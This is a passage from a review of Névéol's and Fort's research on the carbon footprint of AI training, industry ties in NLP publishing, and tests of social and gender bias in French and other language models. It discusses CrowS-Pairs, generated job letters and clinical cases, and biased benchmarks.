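The estimates for individual models can be far off. For BLOOM, a large multilingual model trained in France, the 2025 method gave 220 tonnes, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity supply. In their earlier study, the same three researchers used details of the actual computing centre and got 58.5 tonnes. Such errors matter less for a trend across hundreds of models, unless they grow over time. Changing the assumed speed of the cards to 20% or 35% of the maximum moved the average carbon footprint by only 10% to 17%.

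The evidence that footprints have risen is therefore fairly strong. The authors also suggest that a rebound effect may explain the rise: when something becomes more efficient, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. *Efficiency is Not Enough* (2023) describes how this could happen in a laboratory. A researcher makes a model train in half the time on one card instead of two, then uses the freed capacity to try many more settings and consumes more energy than before.

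This example is hypothetical, and there is little direct evidence for rebound in AI training. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms in general, but says only that efficient training "might" lead to more experiments in AI research. Morand and colleagues have become more cautious. The original title of their paper ended with "Evidencing Rebound Effect", while the revised abstract describes the results as "suggesting" one.

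AI has certainly become much more efficient. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google's figures of a 33-fold fall in energy per median Gemini text prompt in one year, and up to 100 times less energy to train a model. But total energy use for prompts still rises if people send more than 33 times as many, and Google's figures for a single prompt or model don't show whether that happened.

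Efficiency did keep up with demand for a time. Between 2012 and 2018, computing in data centres grew exponentially while their energy use rose by only about 5%, largely because work moved to bigger and more efficient centres. Morand and colleagues cite this result and note that the pattern has since ended.

Showing rebound requires knowing how much computing developers would have bought if the cards had not improved. The 2025 data are not enough to determine this because efficient cards are also newer, and developers had other reasons to train larger models in later years, such as competition and more investment. Comparing similar laboratories that got efficient hardware at different times would be a better test.

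The paper's measure of software efficiency is also weak evidence. It divides the number of calculations used in training by the model's number of parameters (its adjustable values). A small model trained on a lot of text scores badly, even if it performs as well as a larger model that took more energy to train.

The policy conclusion holds whether or not rebound caused the growth, because if totals have risen despite better hardware, better hardware has not been enough. The totals also leave out all later use of the model and the trial runs before the final training run, which can make up half or more of a model's development footprint. Morand and colleagues proposed that papers include a standard table with the training time, the type and number of cards, and the location and efficiency of the data centre. The table would also help with the reproducibility problem, since they had to request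 these details from authors in their earlier study.

### Big Tech in NLP publications

Expensive training also gives an advantage to companies that own the hardware. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and five colleagues, including Névéol and Fort, measured the presence of such companies in NLP research.

The team automatically analyzed 78,187 papers published from 1965 to 2022 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP publications. They searched the authors' affiliations for the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. The share of papers with at least one author from these companies rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. At EMNLP, one of the largest NLP conferences, the share had reached about a quarter.

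The second part covered money that does not appear in an affiliation. The team randomly chose one author from each paper at the ACL 2022 conference, 701 people in all, and looked up their CVs and websites. They wrote to the authors, as European data protection law requires, and removed nine who asked to withdraw and 11 whom they could not reach. Of the remaining 681, 30% worked for a company. Many of the academics also had financial ties to industry:

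| Where they worked or studied | Faculty with industry funding | Students with an industry scholarship or internship |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 81% |
| China | 69% | 75% |
| Europe | 38% | 65% |
| All countries | 66% | 74% |

European students were much closer to their American counterparts than European faculty were to theirs. This may mean that ties to industry are growing in Europe, but Abdalla and colleagues cautioned that one conference is not enough to establish a trend.

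Some of the study's choices understate industry's presence. The list of companies omits OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were not publicly traded, and the team did not count company money given to whole departments. Other choices may have the opposite effect. If a senior professor's website listed no grants, the instructions were to record "unknown" instead of "no", and the percentages cover only people with available information. Professors without industry money may therefore be more likely to be excluded, which would make the 66% too high. The search for company names also allowed small spelling differences, which could produce false matches for a name as short as Meta.

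These problems are unlikely to explain a near-tripling in five years, because the method was the same throughout. But the data measure only how common company ties are, not whether they influence research. An author with a Google grant may have chosen the same topic and reached the same result without it. To show influence, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without company money, or track what people study before and after they receive it.

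High citation counts are also poor evidence that companies influence what researchers study. The median paper with a Meta author received 8 citations a year, compared with 2.1 for Carnegie Mellon University, but useful software, large budgets or good research could explain the gap as easily as corporate power. The study's stated aim was to measure industry's presence, and it left the debate over benefits and harms to others. It did recommend a central database of researchers' financial ties, which would make stronger studies possible, and publicly controlled computing facilities, perhaps paid for by taxes on industry.

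### Reviewing, ethics and work with Karën Fort

Fort works at LORIA, a computer science laboratory in Nancy, and has organised events on ethics in NLP since 2014. After the 2019 survey, she and Névéol turned to peer review, where reviewers can ask for missing details before a paper appears. With Cohen and Mieskes, they taught a tutorial on reviewing NLP research at the ACL conference in 2020. They taught it again at the European conference EACL in 2021, this time with Anna Rogers.

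On 2 April 2024 Fort and Névéol held the study day "Éthique et TAL" at LORIA (TAL is the French abbreviation for NLP). It marked ten years since the first French study day on the subject. The invited speakers were the linguists Emily M. Bender, Steven Bird and Alexis Michaud, and other talks covered carbon footprints, minority languages and discrimination.

Some of the talks were themselves audits of the field. Marjolein Lanzing and Katrin Schulz of the University of Amsterdam analysed a random 50 of the 207 papers they found from 2022 on the harms of language technology. Most proposed technical fixes, even when they traced the harm to wider social problems. Névéol and Fort, with Aaron Boussidan and Fanny Ducel, also presented a small experiment on ChatGPT and devoted part of the paper to how their own choices could have affected the results.

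Névéol takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI legislation in the papers described here. In her June 2026 slides for a seminar at Sciences Po in Paris, Fort put an article about how AI "could ultimately destroy us" under the heading "chiffon rouge" (red rag), meaning a distraction. She contrasted it with what she called the real issues of today, including energy and water use, poorly paid content moderators and the weak coverage of many languages. The slides present joint work with Névéol, but this judgement is Fort's alone, and she gives no argument in the slides for dismissing the catastrophe scenarios.

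## Tests of social bias in language models

Névéol and Fort have also worked together on social bias in language models, or skewed associations that could harm a group of people by demeaning them or depriving them of an opportunity, such as a job. Their first large test was a French version of an American dataset. Since then they have mostly studied the text that models generate.

### French CrowS-Pairs

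In 2020, Nikita Nangia and colleagues published CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 minimal pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other names a different group instead. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including gender, religion, age and disability. For *French CrowS-Pairs* (2022), Névéol, Dupont and colleagues translated 1,467 of these pairs and collected 210 new ones in France.

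One author translated each sentence and another checked it. Many stereotypes needed adapting. Mexicans who love to cook tacos became Moroccans who love to make couscous, and "the projects" became *le neuf-trois*, a nickname for a poor area outside Paris. The team left out 41 pairs that they could not translate or that only made sense in the United States, such as those about police officers' love of doughnuts.

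French grammar made it harder to change only one word. Changing "femmes" to "hommes" in "les femmes sont bavardes" (women are talkative) also changes the adjective, to "bavards". The translators used "parlent à tort et à travers" (talk without thinking) instead, because it is the same for both sexes.

The new pairs came from 26 volunteers, who submitted 229 statements through a citizen science website in 2021. Nearly 60% of the resulting pairs were about nationality or gender, with stereotypes about French regions counted as nationality. The team recruited mostly through French research circles, so the new pairs may miss stereotypes that are common elsewhere in France.

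To score a pair, a program adds up log probabilities in the way described earlier for masked models, but it hides only the words the two sentences share. The word that differs always stays visible. The score of a sentence $S$ is:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{shared words}} \log P(w \mid \text{rest of } S)$$

For "Les femmes ne savent pas conduire" (women can't drive) and the same sentence with *hommes*, the program hides *les*, *ne*, *savent*, *pas* and *conduire* in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives them. If the total were −8.1 for women and −8.6 for men (invented figures), the stereotyped sentence would score higher. The sum leaves out the group's name so that the sentence about men doesn't score higher just because *hommes* is a more common word than *femmes*.

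The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotyped sentence, however small the difference. For disability, CamemBERT did so in 42 of 66 pairs, or 63.6%.

| Kind of bias | Pairs | CamemBERT | FlauBERT | FrALBERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,677 | 59.3 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| Gender | 321 | 54.8 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
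| Religion | 115 | 69.6 | 63.5 | 72.2 | 51.3 |
| Sexual orientation | 91 | 50.5 | 47.2 | 81.3 | 55.0 |
| Age | 90 | 61.1 | 58.9 | 38.9 | 54.4 |
| Disability | 66 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 42.4 | 54.5 |

The three French models scored significantly above 50 overall, but multilingual BERT did not. On the English version, BERT scored 61.3 and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, scored 65.1. All these models date from 2021 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

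The scores for single categories are much less reliable than the totals. With 66 pairs, a model with no preference would score between about 38 and 62 by chance 95% of the time, so CamemBERT's 63.6 is only just outside that range. A score near 50 is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that a model has no preference, that its preferences cancel out, or that it is too weak in French to pick up the stereotype.

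### Faulty pairs and the link to harm

In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues listed many faults in CrowS-Pairs and similar datasets. For example, one pair contrasted "Women always get into situations" with "Men don't always get into situations", which changes the meaning as well as the group. Another compared "poor" with "white". Névéol and colleagues corrected 150 such pairs in translation and also released a corrected English version. The corrections hardly changed the English models' scores, but they could not have changed them much because they affected only a tenth of the pairs.

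A harder problem is whether the sentences express the stereotypes they are meant to. The team asked volunteers which kind of bias each translated sentence showed. Half of the 2,599 answers matched the original category exactly, and in 18% the volunteer saw no bias. For example, "Marie was scared of the spider and shrieked" could simply describe Marie. Névéol and colleagues replied that a consistent preference across many such pairs is evidence of bias, even though a single pair is not. This is a reasonable defence of the overall score, but it doesn't address pairs that have nothing to do with a stereotype.

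Even a perfect set of pairs would only measure which sentences a model gives a higher probability. Users see the text a model writes or the decisions someone makes with it, and these may show different biases. Fanny Ducel, a doctoral student supervised by Névéol and Fort, reviewed this debate with them in *La recherche sur les biais dans les modèles de langue est biaisée* (2024). The review cites research in which different bias measures gave conflicting results, as well as criticism that CrowS-Pairs lacks control pairs. It also cites a paper by Zeerak Talat, Névéol and others from 2022, the same year Névéol published a test of this kind. That paper criticised bias measures for using artificial contexts and not clearly defining what they measure.

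The pairs are also public, so newer models trained on large amounts of web text may have seen them in training. That alone may change a model's score, which makes the pairs less useful for testing these models.

### Comparing languages

*Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary* (Fort, Alonso Alemany et al., 2024) extended the dataset to Arabic, Catalan, Chinese, German, Italian, Maltese and Argentine Spanish, with 11,139 new pairs. The team of more than 20 people also checked the French and English pairs for any that differed by more than one word. They corrected 171 of the 252 they found in French, and grammar prevented a correction in 75 of the others. In English, which has far less grammatical agreement between words, they corrected 272 of 275.

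Most of the models they tested scored above 50, usually between 52 and 58. Fort and colleagues warned that the scores are difficult to compare across languages. For example, the sentence about Mexicans and tacos is about Turks and döner kebabs in German, and about Japanese people and sushi in Chinese, so a difference between the German and Chinese scores could come from the models, the languages or the choice of nationality.

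In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten open models on 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages, including French. He also reworded the English items to see how much scores change when the language stays the same. Every model had a lower average stereotype score in each of the seven languages than in English, which could suggest that the models are fairer in those languages.

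The scores on individual items did not support that interpretation. A model's score on an English item correlated at 0.48 with its score on a reworded version, but only at 0.23 with its score on a translation. Scores on the translated items were about as far from neutral as scores on the English items. The models still had preferences in other languages, but often different ones, and these partly cancelled out in the average.

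Kumar used other datasets and had no native speakers check the translations, so his figures may not apply to French CrowS-Pairs. But his results are a reason not to conclude from the 2022 scores that French models were less biased than English ones. Kumar could not tell whether the models' associations differed between languages or whether translation changed the meaning of the items. He noted that datasets built by people could help, such as *SHADES* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and many co-authors, which has parallel stereotypes in 16 languages.

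### Gaps in bias research

The 2024 literature review also looked at who studies bias and what they study, using 103 papers published between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 89 were about language models, and 73 of those presented a dataset, a measure or a way to reduce bias. Among those 73 papers, 71 covered English and 79% covered only English. In 21 papers, the researchers did not state that the language was English. Sixty papers dealt with gender, and 56 of those considered only men and women. Only seven papers looked at how several kinds of bias combine.

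Of the 89 papers, 35 had an author from a company, and 47 had at least one author at a US institution. Ducel and colleagues argued that this matters because stereotypes differ between cultures, so a method that removes American stereotypes from a model may leave others in place.

The review somewhat exaggerates the dominance of English because it included only papers written in English, as its authors acknowledged. It also does not compare bias research with NLP research in general, where English and American institutions are prominent too. Its figures therefore show that bias research is narrow, but not that it is narrower than the rest of the field.

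### Gender in job application letters

Ducel's thesis is about bias in autoregressive models. Part of it belongs to InExtenso, a project funded by the French national research agency. The name refers to "intrinsic" tests, which use a model's internal probabilities as CrowS-Pairs does, and "extrinsic" tests, which examine its output.

The first extrinsic test used cover letters for job applications. People ask chatbots to write these, and in the talk *Comment caractériser, comprendre et évaluer les biais stéréotypés*, Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024) pointed to a French newspaper article on how to do so. French also makes the writer's gender easy to detect, since a woman writes "je suis motivée" and a man "je suis motivé".

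Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs*, gave six models the start of a letter that did not reveal the applicant's gender, such as "Je possède un diplôme de coiffure" (I have a diploma in hairdressing). They repeated this for 203 occupational fields and obtained 26,694 usable letters. A program then looked for nouns, adjectives and participles that referred to the writer. It labelled each letter masculine or feminine according to the gender of most of these words. Letters with no gendered words were labelled neutral, and ties were labelled ambiguous. The program agreed with a human annotator on 92.8% of 600 letters.

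The main measure is the Gender Gap, the percentage of masculine texts minus the percentage of feminine ones:

$$\text{Gender Gap} = p_m - p_f$$

In French, 42.1% of the letters were masculine and 20.1% feminine, a gap of 22 points. In a smaller Italian test with two models, 50% were masculine and 6.1% feminine, a gap of 43.9 points. *You'll be a nurse, my son!* (Ducel, Névéol and Fort, 2024), a longer version of the study, covers more than 4,100 Italian letters and reports the same overall result, with about eight times as many masculine texts as feminine ones.

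The gap varied widely between models and occupations. Vigogne, a French version of Meta's Llama, wrote more than 74% of its letters as a man and 4.8% as a woman. XGLM, a multilingual model, had a gap of 1 point in French but 14 in Italian. Letters for hairdressing, medical secretarial work and childcare were mostly feminine, and those for masonry and electrical work were mostly masculine.

Part of the overall gap may come from grammar. French uses the masculine as its default form, so template letters in the training data may be masculine. But this would not explain why the gap reverses for childcare, so the differences between occupations are better evidence of stereotyping than the overall figure. The overall figure can also hide stereotyping, because a model that wrote about equal numbers of nurses and builders, and made every nurse a woman and every builder a man, would have a Gender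 Gap of zero.

The second measure, Gender Shift, applies to prompts that do state a gender. It is the percentage of texts whose gender is ambiguous or the opposite of the one stated. When the prompt was masculine, 7.9% of letters were feminine and 2.1% were ambiguous, a Gender Shift of 10%. When the prompt was feminine, the Gender Shift was 18% overall and 52% for applications to drive construction machinery. For men applying for beauty work, it was 42%.

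In 2025 the group turned the two measures into a public ranking of models. In *Introducing MascuLead*, Ducel, André and colleagues (2025) call it the first gender bias leaderboard for languages with gendered word endings. Developers generate French texts in the first person and upload them for scoring, according to MascuLead's *Evaluate the gender bias of your language models*. Ducel, André and colleagues also question whether leaderboards are a good idea. XGLM's results are one reason for doubt, since a model that ranks well in French may do much worse in another language.

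### Men and women in generated clinical cases

The same method works on the synthetic clinical cases that Névéol's group generates as a substitute for confidential records. In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) further trained seven models on 2,048 French clinical cases, 51% of them about men and 48% about women. They then prompted the models to write cases of ten disorders, giving an age, symptoms and other clinical details. A third of the prompts specified a man, a third a woman, and a third no gender. With 100 cases for each combination of model, disorder and gender condition, this produced 21,000 cases. The gender detection program was right for 98% of a sample of 350.

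When the prompt did not mention gender, 64.4% of the cases were about men and 33.5% about women. The nearly balanced training cases cannot explain this. The researchers also compared the cases with estimates for real patients from a French hospital and published sources:

| Disorder | Men per woman, real patients | Men per woman, generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 0.9 | 6.5 |
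| Bladder cancer | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| COVID-19 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Colon cancer | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Depression | 0.5 | 1.8 |

About 60% of real heart attack patients are men, compared with almost 90% in the generated cases. The generated depression cases were mostly about men, although two-thirds of real patients are women. Cases of breast and ovarian cancer were mostly about women, as expected.

The comparison is weakened because the estimates for real patients cover all ages, while each prompt gave a specific age. Men tend to have heart attacks younger than women, so some of the gap would be realistic if the prompts described younger patients. The symptoms could also have suggested whether the patient was a man or a woman. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it appears in disorders as different as colon cancer and depression.

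The right proportion of men to women is less obvious. An equal split makes no sense for prostate cancer. Matching real patients seems better, but Ducel and colleagues pointed out that the real figures partly reflect missed diagnoses, such as heart attacks in women and depression in men. They recommended stating the patient's gender in the prompt, so that whoever builds the dataset chooses the proportions. The models followed the stated gender about 88% of the time. They were least reliable for breast cancer, where the Gender Shift was 23.8%, mostly because they turned male patients into women.

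The study covered models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and did not include commercial systems. The researchers had no medical expert to judge whether the cases were plausible, and they noticed some that were not, such as a patient who was burned while "fishing parrots". They also did not test whether the imbalance causes harm, for example by making a program trained on the cases worse at recognising heart attacks in women. Testing this would be a useful next experiment, since training other programs is one of the main purposes of synthetic cases.

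### Mixed languages and biased benchmarks

The studies of letters and clinical cases went beyond English but examined only gender bias, the most common topic in the group's literature review. In *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs*, Ducel, Névéol and colleagues (2026) studied ethnic bias by testing whether models respond differently to people who mix two languages, as many bilingual speakers do. They gave three large models prompts in Hinglish (Hindi and English) or Spanglish (Spanish and English), along with single-language versions, and compared more than 84,000 pairs of responses.

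About half of the pairs differed in meaning, and Ducel and colleagues judged that a quarter could harm Indian or Hispanic people. The first figure is weak evidence of bias, because a model can give two different answers even to the same prompt. The second is more relevant, but it depends on automatic tools, such as lists of stereotypes and sentiment classifiers, to identify potential harm.

In *Benchmarks are a source of bias in LLMs*, Ducel, Digoin-Caparros and colleagues (2026) examined three tests that developers use to measure models' general ability. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, CommonSenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. They annotated more than 15,000 items by hand and found problems ranging from unequal representation of different groups to openly sexist and racist items.

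If the expected answer to a benchmark question relies on a stereotype, a model scores higher for repeating it. Developers also use benchmarks as training data, so models can also learn the stereotypes from them. The audit is direct evidence of what the benchmarks contain, but measuring the effect of items that rely on stereotypes would require training similar models with and without them.

Ducel's CV in June 2026 listed her thesis defence for that autumn. It also listed a paper under review, *The Umbrella Coup: Alignment, LLMs, and the Misdirection of Ethics Discourse in NLP*, which she wrote with Clémentine Bleuze, Névéol, Emily M. Bender and Fort. The title suggests that they object to how NLP researchers use "alignment" when discussing ethics.
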